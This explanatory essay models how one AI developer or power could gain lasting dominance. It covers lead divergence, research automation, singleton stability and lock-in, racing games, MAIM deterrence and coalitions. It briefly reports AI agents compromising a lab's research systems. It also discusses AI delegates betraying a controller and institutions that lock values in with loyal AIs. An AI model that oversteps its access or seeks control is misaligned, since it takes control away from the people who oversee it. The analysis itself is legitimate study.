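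The first of Sytsma's two routes to dominance is an intelligence explosion at the frontier, which corresponds to a positive λx. Because the gaps are logarithms, the lead itself then grows extremely fast. If λx is 0.5 and nothing else affects the gap, the logarithm doubles every 1.4 years, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, then 16-fold, then 256-fold in a little over four years.

The second route is accumulation, which works even if every gap would close when left alone. While hardware is plentiful, the gaps widen if βρ is greater than λx·λz, meaning that the feedback loop between deployment and learning is stronger than catch-up. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, β and ρ are both 0.9 and each gap decays at 0.2 a year, which gives 0.81 against 0.04. Once hardware runs short, widening depends on reinvestment instead, and the condition becomes βμ > λx(λh + μ). With μ at 0.1, that is 0.09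 against 0.02. A chip shortage can therefore protect the leader, because it can best afford to build more hardware.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing the uncertain parameters at random from ranges in which every value was equally likely. The initial advantages lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. Each run covered 20 years.

| Initial advantage | Capital | Gaps close | Gaps widen, income gap below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
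|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the gaps closed. In runs where the gaps widened but stayed below 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

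These percentages are not probabilities, and most of them follow from the range chosen for λx. That range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5% of runs start with a self-reinforcing technology gap, and given the other ranges, all of these runs must diverge. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. Nearly four in five runs with a positive λx reached that gap, compared with about one in eighteen of the rest. Of the remaining 82, reinvestment in hardware drove 80 and the loop between deployment and learning drove two. In the model, accumulation can produce extreme dominance without an intelligence explosion, but within these ranges it rarely did so in 20 years.

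The upper limit of 0.5 is also doubtful. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year, and assumes that automation would quadruple that rate. If half of that progress counts and a quarter of the leader's extra speed is unavailable to the follower, the gap widens by about 0.53 a year. But this is a fixed amount per year, whereas λx grows in proportion to the gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point, the gap widens faster in the model than the estimate supports.

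Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader had five times its income. A medium-strength package of chip controls and limits on the leader's hardware growth prevented a 100-fold gap in 67.5% of the about 80 runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6.2% of the runs with one. Acting earlier generally helped, especially in runs with an explosion.

The model does not include alliances, loss of control over AI, or catch-up that intensifies as the gap grows. Sytsma acknowledges that including such catch-up would make the gap very large but finite, rather than letting it grow without limit.

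### The case that leads erode

Followers have usually caught up with the leaders in earlier general-purpose technologies, because copying something that works is easier than inventing it. Economists commonly assume that knowledge gained from research and development loses about 15% of its value each year. The four-month lag of open-weight models suggests that AI spreads much faster.

Adding copying to the simple growth curve shows how much it could offset. Suppose copying alone would halve the gap between two actors, measured as a logarithm, in a time h, and capability doubles in a time D. A small gap then widens only if

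b − 1 > D/h

If D is six months and copying takes five years to halve the gap (h = 5 years), b has to exceed 1.1. If copying halves the gap in six months, b has to exceed 2. That is demanding because, with p at most 1, Ord's formula gives a b above 2 only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. Otherwise, leads erode when copying is that fast.

The case for erosion is weakest in its assumption about D. If doublings speed up to one every two weeks while copying still takes six months, b only has to exceed 1.08. A leader could also slow copying by keeping its best models to itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly do. The case for erosion is therefore strong at today's speeds but much weaker in a fast intelligence explosion, when erosion would matter most.

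Safety problems can also slow a leader down. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company shut down part of its training infrastructure on 20 July after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. A two-week pause would reduce a leader's relative advantage by about 5% if the doubling time were six months and by half if it were two weeks, so a leader that pauses for safety loses more of its advantage when progress is faster.

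### How much AI research do AIs do?

Whether doubling times shrink depends largely on how much of the research AIs can take over. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The company said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

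Much of this work still needed supervision. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output.

OpenAI published an update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports its main figures. Agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. The heaviest users ran up bills of up to $23,000 a day, so a lab's budget may increasingly determine how much research it can automate.

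If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.9 times as fast (1/0.54). This rough estimate is generous, because the tasks agents fail at often hold up the rest of the work. At that speed, a six-month doubling time would shrink to a little over three months, and a three-month lead would be worth a factor of about 1.9 instead of 1.4. A two-week doubling time would take a 13-fold speed-up, with agents doing about 92% of the work.

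Computing power could become the limit before then. OpenAI expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, however quickly they come up with them. Sytsma's upper limit relies on an estimate that full automation would make software progress three to six times faster, giving doubling times of one to two months. A three-month lead would then be an advantage of about 3 to 8 times, which would matter a great deal commercially but is far below the 90-fold case. The advantage would be larger only if progress kept accelerating after that speed-up.

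Outside evaluators may have trouble telling when that happens. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, evaluated public models in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also states in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### What forecasters expect

Few forecasts address a singleton directly. One comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose question *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) opened in November 2023 with a multipolar world as the alternative. In November 2025, its 59 forecasters put the chance of a singleton at 33%. They are a small group of volunteers, and nobody can yet check how well they judge such things, because the question isn't due to be settled until 2050. The forecast also predates all of the 2026 evidence on automated research.

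In 2005 Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not emerge eventually, which is a higher probability than the 33%, but he set no deadline and did not require AI to be the cause. Neither forecast is specifically about early leads. A singleton could also come from a treaty or a merger of rival AIs. If those routes are plausible, the chance that a single leader wins outright is lower than the chance of a singleton.

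## How is a world under a single agency modelled, and would it last?

The three sellers in the price war ended up charging 9 because each risked being undercut. A single owner of all three would earn 12 million a month at a price of 10 and 9 million at 9, so it would charge 10, without having to guess what anyone else was planning. An owner that cared more about buyers than profit could charge 6 and just cover its costs.

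A singleton makes the whole world a problem of this kind. The simplest model has one decision-maker, which chooses the plan π that maximises

E[U | π]

where U scores each possible outcome by the agency's goals and E is the average over everything it is uncertain about. Other people and machines still appear in the model, but only as part of the environment, because none of them can overturn the plan.

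A singleton's goals therefore matter more than those of an agent facing competition. A competing seller who charged 11 to fund a charity would lose every customer, while a sole owner could keep doing so as long as people still bought. Two singletons with the same technology but different goals could produce worlds with almost nothing in common.

It is less clear that a singleton's goals would be consistent enough to write down as the utility function U. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where it began, so rivals can take its money by repeatedly offering those swaps. Beren Millidge points out that a singleton has no rivals to exploit this inconsistency.

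### Delegates and factions

The optimisation model also assumes that everyone who carries out the plan shares the planner's goals. When they don't, the planner has a principal-agent problem, in which a delegate uses its position to pursue its own ends. In Millidge's example, a pharaoh can't conquer a province in person and has to send a general, who may decide to make himself pharaoh.

That puts a second player back in the model. Suppose the general gains G from a successful coup and loses L from a failed one, and a coup fails with probability c. The general stays loyal only if

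cL > (1 − c)G

If G is 100 and L is 50, c has to exceed two-thirds. A singleton is a much bigger prize, since whoever seized it would get the whole world. If G is 10,000 and L is still 50, c has to exceed 99.5%.

Millidge thinks coordination costs like these explain why ancient Egypt never became a world state, even though each conquest supplied the means for the next. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, turn a similar idea into an equation. If x is an empire's territory and t is the time since its peak (negative before it), then

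dx/dt = r·x·(1 − e^(αt))

where r is the natural rate of expansion and e^(αt) is an administrative burden that grows exponentially. The empire expands while the burden is below 1 and shrinks afterwards. The curve fits fourteen empires, including the Mongol Empire and Nazi Germany. For Britain, the fitted α is about 7% a year. The British Colonial Service grew at a similar rate, 5% to 7% a year, from roughly 1,000 overseas officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

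This evidence is weaker than it looks because the burden in the equation grows whatever the empire's size, so every modelled empire has to decline eventually. Before fitting their smooth curve, Roman and colleagues also removed some abrupt changes from the data, such as Portugal's loss of 90% of its territory between 1820 and 1822. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) looked at 168 empires and found a different pattern among those that lasted less than three centuries, which typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they suddenly collapsed. The difficulty of coordination probably did limit empires, but we can't tell from the curves by how much.

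An AI could avoid much of the pharaoh's problem by sending a copy of itself and staying in constant contact with it. A copy that wants the same outcome as the original gains nothing by overthrowing it, so G falls to zero. But a copy may not want the same outcome. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) warns that copies of a human mind could end up in conflict because each would care about its own happiness. AI delegates would at least be easier to check, which raises c. A supervisor could test them in simulations, perhaps read their thoughts, and reset them to an earlier version.

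The Palladium magazine essay *God Hates Singletons* argues that factions would form even within a singleton. Armies, intelligence agencies and cities have conflicting practical interests even when they agree on ultimate values, and a singleton has no outside enemy to make them cooperate. These examples all involve people, whose ambitions nobody designed. Among AIs, the danger is that a copy in charge of, for example, energy gradually comes to value producing it for its own sake. How often that would happen depends on how well testing and resets work. Disagreement alone wouldn't end a singleton, since Bostrom allows for any amount of it below the top level.

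### How large can one mind be?

Millidge expects larger minds to be more powerful but slower, because if every thought needs input from all parts of a mind, the mind can't think faster than signals can cross it. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to travel the width of the Earth. It would take about 17 minutes to cross a Dyson sphere (a hypothetical shell of solar collectors around the Sun) as wide as the Earth's orbit, and it takes more than four years to reach Alpha Centauri.

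The same delay is a greater handicap for a faster thinker. To an AI that thought a thousand times as fast as a person, 17 minutes would seem like about twelve days. The far side of the sphere would need local delegates who could act without waiting for instructions, much as Egypt's provinces did.

A colony at Alpha Centauri would have to govern itself. Millidge concludes that how far any one set of values can spread depends on how well an AI can align its successors, and that an AI might not send out a colony if it expected the colony's values to drift. Finnveden and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that if every expedition carried the same stable values, the colonies would need little contact and could agree in advance on a procedure for settling any differences.

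### Forming a singleton by merger

Rival AIs might also merge into one agent. Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* gives the example of a weaker AI that holds 30% of the pair's resources and negotiates its surrender. The stronger AI rewrites its own goals so that it will spend between 0% and 30% of the joint resources on what the weaker one wanted, and both avoid the losses of a war.

Two parties with the same beliefs can merge into one agent whose goal is a weighted sum of their utility functions, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. The economist John Harsanyi proved that this is the right form if the parties want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that nobody can improve for one party without making it worse for the other. Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* that fixed weights no longer work when the parties' beliefs differ.

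In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the cake's colour, and no robot that gives fixed weights to their interests can give them both 27.

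Critch and Russell prove that the agent should multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that the party's beliefs gave to what the agent has since observed. With equal starting weights, a red cake shifts them to 90% for Alice and 10% for Bob. If each year's events were twice as likely on Alice's view as on Bob's, her weight after ten years would be about a thousand times his.

This makes a merger easier to agree on but harder to sustain. The bet produces a total value of 30, while an even split would have produced 40, and one party ends up with nothing. Critch and Russell note that the parties must still be willing to uphold the contract after its bets have been settled. A state could break away at that point unless it had handed its army to the merged AI. To make compromises binding, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the parties design an AI that represents all their interests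 and give it the military power to enforce the deal.

Millidge compares mergers of minds to the evolution of multicellular life, in which single cells joined into much larger bodies and specialised. A liver cell doesn't have to do everything a bacterium does, and a mind inside a larger mind could be equally specialised. The comparison also suggests two ways a merger could fail. Slime moulds spend part of their lives as separate cells, come together to reproduce and then disperse, and AIs might likewise merge only for particular tasks. In cancer, some cells multiply at the body's expense, and parts of a merged mind could start copying themselves in the same way.

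A merger also limits the values the resulting singleton can have. An AI that cares only about paper clips has little to offer potential partners, so Millidge expects a mind that grows by attracting members to have broadly appealing values. This assumes that members are free to refuse to join, but in Hoffman's example the weaker AI might get nothing.

### Would the world ever leave a singleton?

Millidge calls a singleton a "fixed point" that the world doesn't leave once it gets there. Hoffman says that singletons are always stable, because they would have the motive and the means to suppress rivals. This is partly true by definition, since a singleton in Bostrom's sense can prevent any threat to its supremacy. If rebels overthrew a world government after a century, one could say that it had never been a singleton. The practical question is how long an agency that dominated the world would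 stay in power. It might also choose to give up power, as a world republic could by voting to dissolve itself.

Suppose a world without a singleton has a chance p of entering one each year. The probability that it has done so within t years is

1 − (1 − p)^t

If p is 0.1% a year, the cumulative probability is 63% after 1,000 years and more than 99% after 5,000. If the change can't be reversed, even a very small p makes it almost certain eventually.

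Now suppose that a singleton has a chance q of breaking up each year. In the long run, entries and exits must balance, so if S is the share of time that the world spends under a singleton, (1 − S)p = Sq. This gives

S = p/(p + q)

The figures below are illustrative and keep p at 0.1%.

| Yearly chance of exit (q) | Average life of a singleton | Chance of being under one after 1,000 years | Long-run share of time |
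|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 61% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 43% | 50% |
| 0.34% | About 300 years | 22% | 23% |

Bostrom's historical argument is about p. Human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations, and he thinks extending this trend leads to a singleton. But the trend is weak evidence about q, because larger units can keep forming even if none of them lasts. Technology could also raise or lower p. Bostrom expects better surveillance to make a singleton easier to form and cryptography to make some kinds harder.

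The nearest historical evidence for q is how long empires lasted. The 168 in Ciliberti's data lasted 298 years on average, which gives the last row of the table. However, foreign enemies destroyed many empires, and a singleton has none. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World*, a simulation of agrarian societies, 30% of states collapsed from within and growing neighbours annexed the rest. If only the internal collapses counted, q would be about 0.1%, as in the third row.

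That may be too low, because the largest empires in the simulation had few rivals able to invade them, and these empires all collapsed from within. They collapsed because population growth left too few positions for the elite. An AI singleton could avoid that particular problem by making no more copies of itself than it had work for.

The formula also assumes that q stays the same as a singleton ages. This matches Ciliberti's finding that an old empire was about as likely to collapse in any given year as a young one. But a study of 324 premodern states, described in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), found that the risk of collapse rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off.

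The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that a world government with advanced AI could become less likely to lose power over time. A government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Ever-longer terms don't by themselves make a government permanent. Suppose terms double in length, starting at 10 years, and the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each. It has a 35% chance of surviving ten terms, which is over 10,000 years, but it is still certain to fall eventually. It can last forever only if the risk per term shrinks fast enough that the risks over all terms add up to a finite total. If the risk starts at 10% and halves every term, the government has about an 81% chance of never falling.

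Even if most singletons broke up, one would eventually last if the world kept producing new ones and each had a 10% chance of being permanent. But a divided world can become permanent too. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that independent groups could spread through space in different directions until nobody can coordinate them. MacAskill adds that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. If p is now the yearly chance of entering a permanent singleton, and d is the yearly chance of entering a permanent division, the world ends up under a singleton with probability p/(p + d), which is only 50% if the two chances are equal.

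### The case for lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed case that q could be close to zero. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They don't claim that anyone will build one. In their account, past governments fell because of foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology that favoured different values, and rebellion. An institution that dominated the world and staffed itself with loyal AIs could remove all four causes. (Removing death alone might not achieve much. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing.)

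The first step is to preserve the values. A written constitution leaves many questions open, but an institution could store a whole AI mind that understood its founders' intentions and consult it about new cases. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Storing several copies protects against corruption. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being corrupted, the chance that most of them are corrupted is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five.

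The second step is to keep the working AIs loyal as they learn. The institution could reset them often, have less exposed copies supervise them, and put important decisions to a majority vote. The third step is to prevent rebellion, if necessary by assigning a loyal AI to watch every person. The authors estimate that the computing power for this would take up only a small part of a rich AI economy.

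They are least sure of the second step, which requires solving at least a simple version of the alignment problem. Majority votes also protect only against independent errors, and copies of one model tend to make the same errors. A new argument that changed one copy's values might change every copy's values. The authors partly anticipate this and suggest showing copies the evidence in different orders, which would reveal some shared errors but not those that occur whatever the order.

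### Why it might not hold

An essay in Palladium objects that values lose their meaning as the world changes. Americans still value liberty, but the essay argues that the idea has become much less clear since the 18th century, partly because of its own success. Finnveden and colleagues accept that shifts in the concepts behind a goal would be especially hard to handle. As a last resort, their institution could ban the philosophy, or even the technological progress, that might cause such shifts. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could tolerate complete stagnation.

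Palladium also cites results in mathematical logic, including Gödel's incompleteness theorems, as signs that no agent can fully predict its own behaviour. These theorems limit what a formal system can prove about itself. They may rule out a guarantee that an AI will keep its values, but the case for lock-in requires only a high probability that it will.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson responds to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument by saying that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change a great deal, and software decays even though it never dies. Resetting an AI to its original state would address some of this, but the AI would then have to relearn whatever it needed for its work. Hanson adds that even a successful singleton would face competition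 from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues treat aliens as the main exception to their own argument.

In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument that this may be the most important century in history. Lock-in would require extreme reliability. An institution would need an average yearly risk of failure below one in 1.4 million to have an even chance of lasting a million years. The two longest-lived empires in Ciliberti's data lasted about 2,000 years.

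## How are a few rival AI powers modelled?

Safety precautions only delay a singleton, but they can also cause an AI power with rivals close behind to lose its lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off as a game, which later work on AI races has extended.

### The racing model

In the game, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

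A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a rival's success is as good as the team's own, and when e is 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

The number µ sets how much skill matters. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. That outweighs any difference in skill if µ is 0.1, but rarely changes the winner if µ is 10.

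Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win replaces a rival's success, worth s(1 − e) on average, with its own, worth s, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster, but only if the team wins, so it comes to ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

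s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if µ is at least en.

If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', the same reasoning gives

s = x/(en − e + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. Strong teams take more precautions because they expect to win anyway. With two teams and e = 1, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.45, while a team with 0.2 chooses 0.1.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, only the top two matter. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no reason to compete if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or chooses complete safety if Δ is larger than e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses s = 0.2 and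 the risk of disaster is 80%.

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives these risks of disaster:

| µ | Enmity | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
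| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 22% |

**More teams** usually mean more danger. A team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. When capabilities are public, extra teams also shrink the leader's margin. With µ at 1, the average gap between the top two teams is 0.33 when there are two teams and 0.17 when there are five.

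The exception is in the last two rows. When capabilities are private and skill matters a lot, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Going from two teams to five therefore cuts the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. If the teams could see one another's capabilities, the same change would raise the risk from 9.7% to 22%. The exception also assumes that each extra team brings its own talent and money. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts spending toward speed.

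**More enmity** makes winning more valuable compared with letting a rival win. In the model, more enmity never lowers the risk, and it has no effect where teams are already completely safe. For two uninformed teams with µ at 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50% to zero.

The effect of **more information** is harder to judge. Complete ignorance is never the riskiest case, because no team knows whether it needs to gamble. With private information, where each team knows only its own capability, a weak team knows that it does need to gamble. With public information, where teams know everyone's capability, a close runner-up knows that a small cut in safety could win the race. But a leader can also learn that it is far enough ahead to be completely safe. With two teams, µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, this happens in a quarter of races, and public information is less dangerous than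 private.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues described AI developers as close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers are no longer so ignorant, because they can test one another's public models on the day of release. Their unreleased models are still private, so today's race is somewhere between the last two columns.

### Adding luck

In the original game the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

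e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, and m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A score advantage of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the game approaches the 2013 model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change the result. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6. The warning about too much information therefore applies mainly to races where a small lead almost guarantees victory.

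They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a losing state might run dangerous tests of its own. If both states' precautions count equally, each state's own care does less to prevent a disaster, so each has less reason to be careful. In the no-information case with enmity at 0.9, this lowers the equilibrium safety level by 45%, unless the states would otherwise have had more than enough reason to be completely safe.

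Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples show how beliefs about a gap can matter as much as the gap itself. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production without offering proof, and American planners believed the United States was far behind. They learned the truth in 1961, when the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it.

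A wide gap isn't always safer either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy risky technology. In the model, a moderately hostile laggard waits to deploy until it has caught up. When enmity is high, a wider gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work.

### Racing or pacing

These race models end with one winner and a single random outcome, whereas real developers can speed up, slow down and watch how others respond. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up, and the heads of several rival firms voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them.

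In their model, each firm picks a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. If the yearly risk is the same however far ahead of safety the leader is, two thresholds decide the outcome:

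(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

If α = 20% a year, β = 10% and g = ½, the thresholds are 5% and 10%. When the yearly risk is below 5%, the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because the extra growth from racing outweighs the danger. When it is above 10%, constant racing can't be an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing. Between the two thresholds, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

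So restraint is easier when the technology is more dangerous, provided the firms know how dangerous it is. Firms that mistook a 12% risk for a 4% risk would race.

Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Suppose firms discount future profits at 15% a year and both start out pacing. With the other numbers as before, the firms can sustain pacing at a risk of 7% if each firm's progress becomes visible within about 4.7 years. At a risk of 5.5%, it must become visible within about one year.

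Teams can do different things with information in a single race than in a continuing one, which is why this result seems to contradict the 2013 result that information is dangerous. A team in a single race has a reason to cut corners when it sees a rival close behind. If the race continues, a firm that sees a rival speed up can retaliate, and the prospect of retaliation keeps both of them slow. The single-race model applies better if cheating could win the race within months.

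Experiments use simpler versions of this choice. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company moves forward one step in a round if it plays safe and one and a half if it doesn't. Each unsafe choice raises its risk of losing everything after it wins. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works out the equilibria of a similar race between two players who must each play safe throughout or unsafe throughout. If the risk to an always-unsafe winner is below about 52%, both play unsafe. Above 92%, both play safe. In between, either outcome is stable, including in an evolutionary version where successful strategies spread.

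Players who fell behind took more risks. *Humans Are More Diverse* compared people with frontier language models and found that the models tended toward more extreme policies. AI powers that let such models set their strategy may be less likely to choose a policy between full restraint and all-out racing.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Nuclear powers avoid attacking one another because they expect retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out how an AI race might differ. Suppose a first strike costs I and succeeds with probability π, and the retaliation after a failed strike costs D. Striking pays only if the prize is larger than

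(I + (1 − π)D)/π

With I = 10 and π = ½, the prize must exceed 120 if D is 100, and 1,020 if D is 1,000, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. In the paper's AI race, the size of the disaster has no such effect. A developer that holds back doesn't make a catastrophe less likely, since its rival will go ahead anyway.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a threat that could fill this gap. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that bids aggressively for sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a state in a race tries to slow only its rivals, whereas mutual deterrence slows everyone.

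The threat also has to be credible, and the expected loss from failure must outweigh the expected gain from success. Suppose rivals have a 90% chance of detecting the project in time and a 90% chance of stopping it if they do. Their overall chance of stopping it is then 81%, which deters the project only if the prize is worth less than about 4.3 times the loss. If the loss is only a wrecked data centre, world domination could be worth far more than that, so either sabotage must be almost certain to work or the punishment must go well beyond the project itself.

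Both of those 90% figures are open to dispute. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that there must be some level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt before anyone builds something smarter. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing such progress is harder than the proposal acknowledges. A 90-fold gain in software efficiency, unlike a new data centre, would not show up in satellite photographs.

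Wildeford doubts the whole approach of threatening sabotage in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. The threat could also become less stable over time. According to *Against racing to AGI*, if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage. They argue that states will probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone endorses MAIM, so the task is to make those threats more stable. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, likewise treats the original argument largely as a forecast of what states will do. This answers the objection that MAIM is reckless, but not the objection that sabotage would fail, because a state willing to attack could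 still find out about a rival's progress too late.

The precedents for sabotage are mixed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyber operations against Iran's, and American cyber operations against North Korea's. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. In all three cases the stronger side sabotaged the weaker, so none shows that two equals would deter each other.

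MAIM also becomes more fragile as the number of powers grows. Two powers each watch one rival, but five powers each watch four, so the number of watching relationships rises from two to 20. If each relationship carried an independent 2% yearly risk of a false alarm serious enough to provoke an attack, the yearly risk of at least one such alarm would rise from 4% to 33%.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could lower the risk of preventive war by convincing adversaries that it wouldn't use a decisive strategic advantage against them if it gained one. But a promise made before gaining such an advantage is hard to enforce afterwards.

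### Coalitions against the strongest

In the models described so far, each rival acts alone. But the strongest actor may be able to beat any one rival and still lose to several acting together.

Suppose four AI powers, A to D, have 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of the world's usable AI capacity, and the side with more capacity always wins. A can defeat any one of the others, but B and C can defeat A without D's help, since they have 45% between them.

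A could respond by offering B an alliance, since together they have 65% and can easily defeat the other two. But even if they split the captured 35% equally, A would have 57.5% and B 42.5%, with nobody left to help B. A far-sighted B would therefore refuse unless A could make a binding promise. This is why coalitions tend to form against the strongest power, though a short-sighted or frightened B might still join A.

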